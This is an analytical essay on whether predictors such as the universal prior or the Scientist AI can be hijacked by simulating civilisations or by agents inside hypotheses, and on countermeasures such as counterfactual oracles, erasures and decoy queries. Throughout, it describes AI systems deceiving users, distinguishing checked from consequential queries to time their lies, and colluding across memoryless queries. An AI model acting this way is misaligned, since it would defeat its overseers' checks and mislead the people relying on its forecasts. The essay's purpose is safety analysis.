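The inhabitants' effort is worthwhile only if someone relies on a predictor that gives their program a high weight. They can influence the exact universal prior but, as noted earlier, they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but anyone who builds one has to limit running time and will probably favour fast programs. The inhabitants' program is extremely slow because it simulates an entire universe, so it may have almost no weight in such a predictor.

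The problem gets worse when the inhabitants simulate themselves. If the predictor runs their universe, a full simulation of the predictor contains a copy of that universe, which contains another simulation, and each level runs more slowly than the one above it. By the time the inhabitants' simulation reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment has already passed in their universe.

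Defenders of Christiano's argument reply that the inhabitants don't need a full simulation. An expert advising a government can guess how officials will decide which advisers to trust without simulating the government. The inhabitants could likewise reason about what kinds of civilisation exist and what those civilisations usually want to predict. This answers the problem of nested simulations fairly well, because the inhabitants can use general knowledge without copying every level. It is less relevant to whether a practical predictor would give such a slow program any weight, which depends on how the predictor limits computation.

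The diagonal argument also applies here, since a universe able to foresee its own output could do the opposite. Theorists can remove the contradiction by allowing random answers, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only stable strategy is to play at random. Some critics concluded that the inhabitants could then send nothing but noise. Others replied that many situations have only a few stable outcomes. If there were $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two of them were stable, the result would still carry 99 bits of information. Neither side produced a formal model of the inhabitants' situation, so it isn't clear whether it is closer to rock-paper-scissors or to a situation with few stable outcomes.

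Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he thinks Adversaria would have to meet many conditions. Its universe must be simple and still produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take too many bits to specify. The civilisation must care strongly about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to run a huge number of simulations, and perhaps coordinate with others attempting the same thing. Predictoria must also be simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Charlie Steiner was similarly relaxed in the title of his 2022 LessWrong post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*.

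The inhabitants may also lose interest in influencing the prior if nobody trusts it. Xu suggests that other civilisations may reason as we do, conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to use it for decisions, which would leave no decisions to influence. But a single careless civilisation would make the effort worthwhile again. For instance, a civilisation with vast computing power might start relying on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody thought of the idea.

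Others have argued that simulators can't influence a real AI that always acts as though it were outside a simulation, although they can tamper with its simulated copies. This policy might work for an AI with its own goals, but the AI's designers would first have to define formally which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody knows how. If the AI is still learning what people want, the simulators may also be able to distort what it learns.

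The policy seems even harder to apply to a predictor, because a predictor has no separate step for choosing which agents to trust. If the simulators hold most of the weight, their false answer is the predictor's belief. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that, to whoever holds the prior, malign agents are just beliefs about the world.

### A predictor outside its own world

Vanessa Kosoy thinks these debates pay too much attention to the universal prior. In a review of Xu's essay, she traces the problem to the predictor being "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses refer directly to what it observes, as if the predictor were looking at the world from outside. Such a hypothesis needs a bridge rule, such as the instructions for finding the camera, to connect the state of the world to the predictor's observations.

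She illustrates this with a story about a vastly intelligent being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but physics doesn't explain why it sees through its own eyes instead of a wizard's or a milkmaid's. It then considers what kinds of civilisation simple universes produce, and finds that many of them would want to simulate this world from the summoned being's point of view. These simulators would store that point of view where a simple rule could find it, so that the being would conclude that it was in their simulation. The simulation hypothesis doesn't simplify the physics, but it so shortens the bridge rule, which locates the being's point of view within the physics, that the being finds it the most probable hypothesis. The being decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

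In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy argues that the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. If so, when a predictor penalises hypotheses for length, much of the penalty comes from specifying where the predictor's observations come from, which is where the simulators have their advantage.

Wyeth changed his mind for a related reason. The universal prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Under that prior, its observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so being attached to a robot is unlikely and needs explaining. Adversaria supplies an explanation, because it simulates only decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to a philosopher who reasons that he was unlikely to be a conscious mind, and therefore that a conscious God must have made the universe with him in mind. We know that any predictor of our universe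 is part of it, and a predictor that took this into account would have less to explain.

Kosoy argues that the problem requires a bias towards simple explanations, a cartesian point of view, and enough intelligence to estimate what other universes contain. None of these is unique to Solomonoff's prior, so she expects the problem to also affect predictors that favour fast programs, and neural networks once they are capable enough. She proposes removing the cartesian point of view, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is her attempt at a theory in which the predictor is part of the world it models. David Matolcsi also thinks the problem does not depend on the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he argues that simulators could manipulate even an oracle that always honestly does its best to predict what will happen.

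Kosoy calls her review an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later, but her diagnosis explains why so much of the accounting concerns the camera. It also gives a reason to doubt that the problem would disappear just because nobody can compute the universal prior.

### Secrets that the agents can compute

Suppose the pension fund becomes suspicious, so it removes the company's name and the date from its question and doesn't mention that a purchase depends on the answer. This would hinder the informed accountant if he learned about the fund only from the query. It wouldn't hinder inhabitants who have simulated the fund, because they can observe the simulated meeting where the trustees decide what to ask and why. How well an agent can tell consequential queries from checked ones depends on everything the agent can observe. For these inhabitants, that includes whatever they can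 compute about our world, so they may easily tell the two kinds of query apart even when the wording is identical.

Adding random numbers to the query doesn't help much either. Suppose the fund generates a 30-bit random code and includes it in the data. Inhabitants who can't predict the code have to guess it, so their hypothesis loses 30 bits. An honest hypothesis can't predict the code any better, so it also loses 30 bits and the odds between the two stay the same. Secrecy works against these agents only if it makes the data harder to predict for them than for the honest hypotheses.

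Users might reduce the inhabitants' influence by following one of Xu's suggestions, which is to choose their version of the universal prior according to very precise historical data. The inhabitants could then find out which version it was only by simulating that history in great detail. If they couldn't, they would lose the advantage of concentrating on versions that favour them. On Xu's figures, they would lose 20 to 30 bits (one in a million to one in a billion) but keep the 10 bits they gain by ignoring unimportant decisions. Xu notes that such histories might be easy to simulate in some universes, and that civilisations favoured by different versions might coordinate.

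The fund would be better protected if it made its choice later instead of hiding one it had already made. It could roll dice after it receives the forecasts to decide which of them to act on. If the dice are truly random, the inhabitants can't predict the result by simulation, so they risk lying on a forecast that the fund will check instead of acting on. But dice can't make a five-year forecast checkable today, and the inhabitants know which forecasts can't be checked yet. Hiding the query can therefore protect the fund only against agents who lack the knowledge or computing power to reconstruct it, and who have to rely on what the predictor's own data and queries reveal.

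## Agents that infer their situation from the training data and the query

An agent far too weak to survey possible universes can still learn about predictors by reading, as people do. Research papers explain how AI predictors work, companies advertise what theirs can do, and newspapers report who relies on them. A hypothesis that predicts what educated people write must therefore model people who know these things. One of these modeled people may have a general belief that predictors use models of people, and can then infer from the query which question somebody is asking, when, and probably why.

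### What the training data supply

The general belief adds almost nothing to the length of a hypothesis that already has to model such people. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They expect the model's training data to include texts that earlier predictors influenced, and examples of prompts with their outputs. A modelled person could learn from this material what queries look like and what people do with the answers.

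People who know that predictors model people don't usually conclude that they are one of the models. Most people who read about these systems carry on with their lives, and an accurate model of them does the same. Some people already believe that they live in a simulation, and Hubinger and colleagues see no harm in a predictor that reproduces this belief. The harm begins when a modelled person gets evidence that the real person would not have, and acts on it to influence the world outside the predictor.

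In one proposed example, a language model runs a company by simulating an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers are steering a company and conclude that he is in a simulation, and nobody knows what he would do next. A simulated person might also notice flaws in the simulation. The predictor determines what that person perceives, so it could keep them from noticing, but this might make the simulation less accurate. The Gates example seems weaker than it first looks, because the real Gates would have a simpler explanation for such an interview, which is that someone is running a company on his advice. To conclude instead that he is a model, he would need a clue that is much more likely in a simulation than in a real interview with an odd interviewer.

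### What the query adds

Whether the agents inside a hypothesis see the query depends on what the hypothesis models. If it describes how a company earns its money, the context of the query changes what is true in the modelled world, but nobody in that world reads the question. If the hypothesis instead models someone who answers questions, such as an expert writing to a client, that person receives the query as a question to answer. Hypotheses of this kind can gain weight by predicting the many interviews, examination scripts and advice columns in human data.

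Suppose the informed accountant is such an expert, and that he knows from general reading that about one query in twenty is consequential. The fund's query asks about the next five years, which is ten times as common among consequential queries as among checked ones. It bears a date just before the trustees meet, which is four times as common, and it includes earlier answers about the same company, which is three times as common. None of these clues alone would make the query more likely than not to be consequential. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 120, from 1 to 19 against to about 6 to 1 in favour, a probability of 86 per cent. (The figures are invented, but the calculation is the one that any Bayesian reasoner would make.)

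An agent normally keeps a persistent internal state that stores its goals, defining attributes and situation, and it updates this state as observations arrive. The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps no such state between queries. They warn that a hidden agent could still try to reconstruct one by "inferring situational awareness through the bits of the question X".

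An agent inside a hypothesis has to reconstruct only its situation for each query. Its goals and attributes are part of the hypothesis, which comes from the training data and persists between queries. Even without any memory of earlier queries, the agent can resume a plan if the current query reveals enough about its situation.

Users may even supply the history. If the fund pastes in last quarter's forecast and asks for an update, the accountant can read what he wrote before and keep his story consistent. Bengio and colleagues note that feeding the system's answers and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. Even if the old answers are left out, the accountant may be able to recover them. The Scientist AI gives identical queries identical answers, so if he can guess the wording of an earlier query, he can work out what he must have replied.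 This might be feasible if the fund uses a standard form, but not if the earlier query was long and full of details he can't know.

### Queries that bring in a better-informed agent

A query can also change which agents the predictor is modelling. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from an exceptional human player in 1990, but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022. Similarly, asking a predictor for outstanding work makes it more likely to model an AI as the author.

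They worry most about requests such as "a full solution to the AI alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If people are very unlikely to find a solution within a year, the predictor may assign the highest probability to the author being a deceptive AI that wrote the document to manipulate readers. That AI would not need a theory of other universes, because it would know from ordinary records that people in its past consulted predictors. It would only have to publish something that would mislead those people if a predictor showed it to them early.

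A predictor can imitate a malign superintelligence if it can model the possibility that such systems could exist and might try to do harm, even if it isn't superintelligent itself and has seen no malign AI in its data. A weak predictor would be bad at guessing what a much cleverer system would write, but its advice could still be harmful, as could the advice of a human expert doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive that the advice would tend to be harmful. It is less clear how much damage a poor imitation could do, which probably depends on how carefully people check it.

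### Anthropic capture

In all these cases, the predictor assumes its data come from the real world, even if it misjudges who wrote them. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "anthropic capture" for cases where the predictor instead comes to believe that a simulation generated its training data. (Anthropic reasoning means inferring where an observer is from what it observes.) The predictor might then forecast that the simulators are about to alter the world. If a malign AI runs the simulation, it can make the predictor output nearly anything by changing what happens next in the simulation.

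Capture could happen in two ways. The predictor might find the simulation hypothesis probable from the start, for instance because it expects a future AI to run many simulations of it in order to influence it. Or a query about an unlikely event could make the hypothesis probable. Suppose a predictor thinks there is one chance in a million that a simulator produced its data, and the fund asks what will follow if a fair coin lands heads thirty times running. Without a simulator, the chance of thirty heads is about one in a billion. If a simulator would stage such a striking event one time in ten, then conditioning on it moves the odds from a million to one against a simulation to about a hundred to one in favour.

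Thirty heads in a row raise the odds that the agent is in a simulation, unlike the random code in the earlier example. They are just as improbable as any other sequence of thirty tosses, but a simulator has a reason to pick them.

Careful wording can't solve the problem, because anything a query describes could also happen in a simulation. Users could ask only about likely conditions, but much of the predictor's usefulness comes from asking about unusual ones. The probability that the predictor assigns to being in a simulation is therefore a floor, and asking about anything less likely is risky. The possibility that a malign AI is already at large and faking the evidence creates a similar floor, but users can lower that one by training only on older data and asking only about the past. Hubinger and colleagues know of no similar way to lower the floor for simulations.

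### Two ways to conceive of the cameras

They trace capture to how the predictor conceives of its "cameras", the processes that turn the world into data. For a language model, the camera is the whole procedure by which text reaches the internet and developers collect it, filter it and convert it into training data. A good predictor has to model this procedure as well as the world, because only some parts of the world reach the data.

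A predictor may have a specific, physical understanding of its cameras. It can be unsure of the details, but it considers only physical processes that exist in the world today and predicts what they will record. In the fund example, it predicts what this company's published accounts will show. A simulated company's accounts are irrelevant, even if they match the real ones exactly, because they come from a different camera. This protects the predictor as long as its understanding of the camera is correct.

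Alternatively, the predictor may infer the source of its data. It then considers every process that could have produced the same record, as a predictor using the universal prior does. These include a camera in the real world and a camera in a simulation. Both have recorded the same things so far, so the predictor can't use past data to tell them apart. They differ only in their priors and forecasts. In Kosoy's terms, uncertainty about the bridge rule allows the simulators to influence the predictor.

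Hubinger and colleagues consider two ways a predictor might avoid being misled by the simulation hypothesis, and doubt both. First, training does not require the predictor to think about simulations, so it might not devote any capacity to them. But if it learns a general procedure that searches for hypotheses to explain its data, the search will also turn up the simulation hypothesis. Second, the predictor might consider the hypothesis and dismiss it on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They think it would be hard to get this from a system that only predicts, and that it would probably take something more like an agent, which the approach is meant to avoid.

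They think the best outcome would be a predictor that always has the physical conception. They don't know how to guarantee this, and they think developers could be confident of it only by inspecting the predictor's internal workings.

The first hope looks especially weak for the Scientist AI, because its designers want it to weigh many competing theories. The source and date labels in their later design should help the AI identify the process behind its data. However, such labels are themselves data, as Hubinger and colleagues note of web addresses and dates, and a simulator that can produce a claim can also fake its label.

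### A network, a character and a hypothesis

People use "situational awareness" for three things. A trained network may represent facts about itself, a character may say it is in a simulation, and an agent in a hypothesis may change a forecast because it believes it is in a simulation. Only the third makes a hypothesis malign, and people can easily mistake evidence about the first two for evidence about the third.

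Hubinger and colleagues give a simple case of a network that represents its situation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 generated a short article on the future of AI, then completed the sentence "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the same sentence came at the top of the article, the model completed it with "Sophia". The article's text, or the position of the sentence, had apparently raised the probability the model assigned to an AI author. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so it may just have learned to describe itself as an AI. Either way, the answer "an AI writer" was probably right, and it served no goal of the network's own.

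Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, asks what experiment would be good evidence of "real" situational awareness in a language model, and finds the question so hard that he wonders whether he has the right concept. The question is narrower for malignity, because the facts a network stores about itself, however many, are harmless unless something uses them to choose an answer for the effect it will have. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that training on fixed data gives the network no direct incentive to choose answers this way. An agent inside a hypothesis doesn't need that incentive from training, because it already has a goal.

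*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the language model together with the procedure that draws words from it, from the characters it plays. On this account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and doesn't settle on one character. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up and asks what object it was thinking of. If the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Similarly, a range of characters can fit a conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range.

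A character can still have a theory of what it is. Shanahan and colleagues expect it to draw on the prompt, the conversation and technical literature in the training data, the same sources that inform the accountant. But the theory may not settle what a character that wants to survive would try to protect. It might be the servers it runs on, the process that serves all its users, one conversation, or a saved copy that someone could restart later. So even a character that correctly says it runs on a computer may have no definite aim that a forecast could advance.

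Shanahan and colleagues don't find this entirely reassuring. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a real account, knowing that it was only playing a part hardly helps the victim. They also describe a chatbot that plays a dishonest car dealer. It lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. To lie well, the dealer needs to learn what each buyer knows, and an investigator can expose the lies by playing both buyers and comparing the answers. Their account covers models before fine-tuning, and they are unsure whether the distinction between simulator and character still holds afterwards. This doubt matters in practice because companies fine-tune nearly all the assistants they sell.

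A character can mislead a language model even if the model doesn't literally run it. As with Christiano's inhabitants, it is enough for the model to make a good guess at what the character would choose. Davis, who defends the idea of models as simulators, accepts that they probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time. This weakens the claim that the character itself makes choices.

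| Condition | Network that represents facts about itself | Character that says it is simulated | Agent in a malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices affect the prediction | No, representing facts involves no choice | Yes, if users take its words as the answer | Yes |
| It infers that someone uses its behaviour as a prediction | It may represent this | It may say so because the story calls for it | Yes |
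| It knows which behaviour counts | It may represent this | Often, since its replies are what the user reads | Yes |
| It knows what the users will do | Only as far as data and query show | Only as far as data and query show | Yes |
| It cares about the result | No | Only as part of the role | Yes |
| It can tell consequential queries from checked ones | Perhaps | Perhaps, but few roles require it | Yes |

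Caring "only as part of the role" can be enough to affect the answer. If the role determines the answer, a character who wants the sale to go through will recommend the company, whether or not anything really wants the sale. The more important difference is how the agent's words become a forecast. A character that announces that it is in a simulation resembles many characters in science fiction, and a predictor that expects it to say so is right about the text. In a chat, the user may take such a character's words as advice, but the Scientist AI's separation of claims from facts should prevent that.

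An agent can corrupt an estimate of what is true only if some hypothesis ties the truth to the agent's own verdict. Such a hypothesis could arise naturally if, for example, the informed accountant has been right about every past quarter that the fund checked. The rule "whatever this accountant concludes is true" is then short and fits the whole record, and nothing in the record shows that it fails on the five-year question.

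## Withholding the query's context from hypotheses

The informed accountant can exploit the five-year question only if he recognises it as the one that matters. The fund controls what goes into its queries and the predictor's developers control the training data, so together they can try to keep him from recognising it. Researchers devised some methods for this with hidden agents in mind, and others for AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions.

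| Restriction | What it tries to keep from the agent | Condition for malignity that it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI out of the query | That a machine will produce the answer | The agent infers that someone uses its behaviour as a prediction |
| Stipulate that the answer has no effect | Any prospect of influencing the user | The agent knows what the users will do |
| Start afresh at each query | Earlier queries and answers | The agent can tell consequential queries from checked ones |
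| Remove predictors from the training data | How predictors work and who relies on them | The agent infers that it is in use, and knows what the users will do |
| Make checked and consequential queries look alike | Which answers people will act on | The agent can tell consequential queries from checked ones |

All five work only against agents who learn about our world from the query and the training data. Agents who can simulate the fund's meetings, as Christiano's inhabitants can, already know what the fund is hiding.

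### Leaving the AI out of the query

Bengio and colleagues advised in 2025 that a query to the Scientist AI should not refer to the AI itself. The fund would ask whether the company will be able to pay its debts in five years, rather than what the predictor thinks of the company's chances. A modelled expert who reads the question might then mistake it for an ordinary letter from a client.

This is easy to do, but it removes only a small clue. The accountant recognised the fund's query from its five-year horizon, its date and the earlier answers pasted into it. On the invented figures used before, these clues together made him 86 per cent sure that the query was consequential. If the fund leaves out the earlier answers, he is 68 per cent sure, and if it also leaves out the date, 34 per cent. None of these figures depends on whether the query mentions an AI. The format may also be a clue, since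 few clients send an expert a question, a block of context and a candidate answer to rate.

Some queries have to mention the AI. The guardrail in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues estimates how much more likely a harm becomes if the system releases an answer than if it withholds it, so its query has to refer to the answer. Where users can't avoid mentioning the AI, the 2025 paper suggests adding a premise that the AI has no connection to the outside world. The guardrail can't use that premise, because it has to estimate the answer's effect on the outside world.

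### Stipulating that nobody will read the answer

A query with such a premise is a counterfactual query. The AI estimates how likely an event is on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the answer immediately. The idea goes back to the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it for the worst case they could think of, in which an oracle of unlimited intelligence wants to escape human control and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it.

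Their oracle answers a question and shuts down. A random device then usually passes the answer on to the users, and the oracle gets a reward of zero. Occasionally the device triggers an "erasure" instead. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and $o$ the oracle's answer. Let $I_E$ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The reward is

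$$R = I_E\,S(F,o), \qquad \text{for example with } S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2.$$

The function $S$ is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting its actual expectation. It is rewarded only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricks the users into releasing the oracle gets no reward, because the users read an answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

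Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were erased before anyone saw them, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a forecast was public, the company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones, because it kept forecasting the profits companies would have made if nobody had seen the forecasts.

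Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual queries because anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

In practice, people must also specify the question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. After an erasure, they must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict that they would and forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

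The safety argument holds for the oracle it describes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

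But the designers chose that oracle's reward, whereas the accountant wants the sale to go through, a goal nobody chose for him. If a query asks him to assume that nobody will read his answer, he can reason that his answer makes no difference if the assumption is true. He therefore needs to consider only the case where it is false, and in that case lying serves his goal. The premise may even help him, since a sentence about deleting the machine's output is a strong hint that a machine is producing it.

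Real erasures give better protection than imagined ones because each is also a checked query, and the accountant can't know which answers the random device will erase. But they are rare. If the fund erases one answer in a hundred, a single lie about the purchase has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the trustees. Erasures are more useful against a plan that needs many lies. If the fund erased half its answers, ten lies in a row would all get through about once in a thousand attempts, but the fund would have to make half its decisions without a forecast.

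A premise that the data contradict causes a different problem. The conditional probability of $Y$ given $X$ is a ratio:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X, Y)}{P(X)}$$

Suppose the training data record as a fact that the trustees read last Tuesday's answer, and a user asks what will happen to the company assuming they deleted it unread. Every hypothesis that still has any weight gives this premise a probability of zero, so the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which has no definite value. Answers of 0.05 and 0.95 satisfy the definition equally well, so training favours neither. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could then pick whichever number suits it. They therefore require the premise to be consistent with what the predictor knows. A premise about the future usually meets this requirement, because somebody might delete the next answer.

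If the premise is possible but unlikely, the answer is well defined but may come from a strange world. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the predictor to assume that a random number generator's result led people to ignore the predictor's output. They worry that in a world where nobody reads the output, a deceptive AI may already have taken over.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the predictor gives such a takeover one chance in 10,000 and is sure that nobody would read its answers afterwards, while in normal times the fund leaves one answer in 1,000 unread. Learning that an answer went unread multiplies the odds of a takeover by 1,000, which raises its probability to about 9 per cent. A premise about the random number itself is safer, because any given number is equally likely with or without a takeover unless the AI has tampered with the generator.

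Bengio and colleagues say earlier work on counterfactual disconnection helped inspire their 2026 design, but the predictor in that design may forecast the effects of its own answers.

### Starting afresh at each query

The Scientist AI carries nothing over from one query to the next. This is an advantage over a predictor that reads one long sequence, as Solomonoff's does. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expects attackers to design a hypothesis that departs from the truth only late in the sequence, so users couldn't protect themselves just by watching the predictor for a long time before relying on it.

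If every query starts afresh, an agent can't count how many came before. Suppose the fund asks a thousand trial questions before it trusts the predictor with money. An agent with a memory could answer all thousand honestly and lie on the next, but without a memory, he wouldn't know whether the trial had ended.

A date in the query gives the accountant back much of the information he lost when the context was withheld. The Scientist AI may have trouble doing without dates, since its 2026 design attaches them to recorded claims, and these labels help the predictor see through other people's lies. If a query includes last month's news, the accountant can therefore tell roughly when the fund is asking, which helps him time his own lies.

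Agents without memories can also work together if they want the same thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe this problem for a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Suppose a 5-bit message is too short to do harm, but users need to choose among 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is harmless alone, but the two oracles could pick halves that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first oracle before running the next.

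The fund faces the same difficulty if it asks separately about the company's debts, cash and lawsuits. The accountant answers each question without remembering the others, but he wants the same sale each time, so he slants all three answers in the same direction. The fund could prevent this by checking each answer before asking the next question, if it had time to wait until the truth was known.

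### Removing predictors from the training data

Developers could go further and delete everything that describes AI predictors, their users and their methods. The people in the predictor's hypotheses would then never have heard of AI predictors. A modelled accountant writing to a client, for example, would have no reason to think his letter was anything other than an ordinary letter.

Steve Byrnes describes a related idea in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he offers as preliminary brainstorming. His oracle builds a model of the world in which no entity is labelled "me". It may learn from newspapers that a research project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but even if it is running on that supercomputer, it doesn't conclude that it is the project. To find a cure for cancer, its users program it to search for the "least improbable scenario" in which someone discovers one within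 ten years, then read the cure in the description of that scenario.

Once the cure is in the news, the oracle's model of the world will include the oracle in Mexico. If users then ask about Alzheimer's disease, the most likely scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle, and the answer will depend on a prediction of what the oracle in Mexico would advise. Byrnes therefore suggests asking for a cure found by people "with no access to any AI oracles". This premise seems better than one about deleted answers, because it is easy to satisfy (plenty of laboratories work without an oracle) and it directs the predictor towards research that nobody has asked a machine to write.

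One commenter suggested keeping information about the system out of its data. Byrnes replied that to steer the world through its answers, a system must know both what it is doing and what effects that will have. Removing information about predictors from the data targets the second kind of knowledge, while Byrnes would design the software to prevent the first. Another commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from problems of agency, but objected that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training would tend to produce a system that knows this about itself.

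Byrnes used Solomonoff's method as an example of self-unawareness, since a computer that runs it doesn't need the thought "I am a computer running Solomonoff's method". He later corrected this. The computer chooses an algorithm that predicts the data, and he admits it is "not so obvious" whether that algorithm is self-unaware. The correction matters here because the chosen algorithm is the hypothesis. A predictor may have no concept of itself while an agent in one of its hypotheses knows what the predictor is for. The agent needs to know about the predictor to mislead it, whether or not the predictor knows about itself.

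Deleting the data thoroughly is hard. The commenter who had suggested it to Byrnes doubted that it would work. He or she had once worked for a company that removed personal details from its advertising data before exporting them from the European Union. The result met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could narrow any customer down to about three people on average. Predictors leave similar traces. If many funds trade on AI forecasts, prices will move in ways that are hard to explain without those forecasts. The predictor is meant to infer hidden causes from their effects, so a hypothesis that includes the deleted predictors may gain weight because it explains the prices.

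Jacob Cannell's proposal avoids such traces by never using our world's data. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he suggests raising artificial agents in closed simulations to see whether they use power for the good of others. The simulated worlds have magic in place of technology, and their inhabitants have no words for computation or simulation. In the riskier cases, only a score leaves the simulation. Cannell argues that a mind's abilities depend on what it has learned, so a von Neumann or an Einstein born in a village around 400 BC might have become a Plato at best, and more probably a farmer.

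Cannell worries mainly about religion. An agent who believes that life is a test, with a reward or punishment after death, has a reason to behave well whatever its real values are, so the experimenters would learn little from its good behaviour. He would prefer worlds without such beliefs, or with a religion whose rules have nothing to do with kindness. His concern shows that an agent can suspect that someone is judging it without knowing that computers exist. An agent can also understand, without knowing about computers, that people act on forecasts and that someone could gain by corrupting them. A Greek of 400 BC knew that kings consulted Delphi before a war and acted on the answer, and he could have seen why someone might bribe the priestess.

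A closed simulation can't supply the fund's forecast, because a predictor that has learned only about wizards and farmers has no information about corporate debt. Cannell intends the simulation to test a design, and his estimate of its cost includes a final training run outside it, so the system that people would eventually use does learn about the modern world. For a predictor of human affairs, this restriction can reduce what the agents know, but removing nearly all of that knowledge would also remove most of the predictor's value.

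### Making checked and consequential queries look alike

An agent can save its lies for consequential queries only if it can recognise those queries. The fund could therefore try to make its checks look as important as its purchases, instead of trying to hide its purpose.

Random selection achieves part of this. Wei Dai summed up the connection in the title of a 2019 LessWrong post, "Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes". In other words, an erasure is a randomly chosen training episode. Because the choice comes after the answer and doesn't depend on it, no clue in the query can show whether the answer will be checked. But the accountant doesn't need to know whether he will be checked. He can choose to lie only when the stakes look high, and if high stakes are rare, a random check will seldom fall on one of his lies.

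The fund can add decoys, which are checked queries that look consequential. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not published results. Suppose that the fund asks 100 checked queries and that a fraction $q$ of them are perfect decoys. An agent that deviates on every query that looks consequential, and on no others, loses about 6.64 bits each time the truth about a decoy arrives, as before. Its expected loss is

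$$6.64 \times 100\,q \text{ bits.}$$

| Share of decoys among checked queries | Expected number in 100 | Expected loss in bits | Chance that the agent meets no decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 6.6 | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 33 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 133 | about 1 in 5 billion |

At a decoy rate of one in a thousand, the agent will probably never meet a decoy, and its hypothesis keeps all its weight until the day of the purchase. At one in five, the agent expects to lie on about twenty decoys, and the odds of its hypothesis against an honest rival fall by a factor of about $10^{40}$. The fund needs far fewer, since four decoys are enough to cancel a head start of 20 bits. An agent that suspects a trap and stays honest does no harm, because the fund then gets a correct forecast.

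This calculation assumes that the agent can't tell decoys from real purchases, so it may understate how many decoys the fund needs. If the agent correctly identifies nine in ten of each, its hypothesis loses only about 13 bits over twenty decoys. A hypothesis that starts 20 bits ahead therefore stays ahead, and the agent can still lie about 90 per cent of the real purchases. The fund could respond with more decoys, and over forty of the same quality the hypothesis would lose about 27 bits. Small lies, such as the understated risk that loses about 0.2 bits each time, are harder to deter, and the fund would need about a hundred decoys to cancel the same lead.

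Good decoys are difficult to make because the fund must be able to learn the right answer soon, while the question must look as though nobody will know the answer for years. If the fund takes a company from 2019, asks whether it will be solvent in 2024, and changes the dates, a modelled expert who has read about the company's collapse will recognise it and realise that the answer is already known. The fund would do better with private companies whose accounts never entered the training data. It would also have to invent details, such as a price, a seller and a meeting of the trustees, that are consistent with everything the expert knows about real purchases.

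### What a query cannot leave out

However well the fund disguises its query, the details that make a forecast useful are often the ones that show how much depends on it. Anyone who understands business can see why someone might want to know whether a particular company will be solvent in five years. The fund could remove the company's name, its industry and the size of its debts, but the predictor could then give only the average for companies in general, which the trustees could look up themselves.

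Taylor's sealed room has the same difficulty. Agents elsewhere in the universe can target the forecast of the person's conclusions only if they can guess the sensor record that the users feed to the predictor. But the users can't withhold that record from the hypotheses, because a hypothesis gains weight by matching it.

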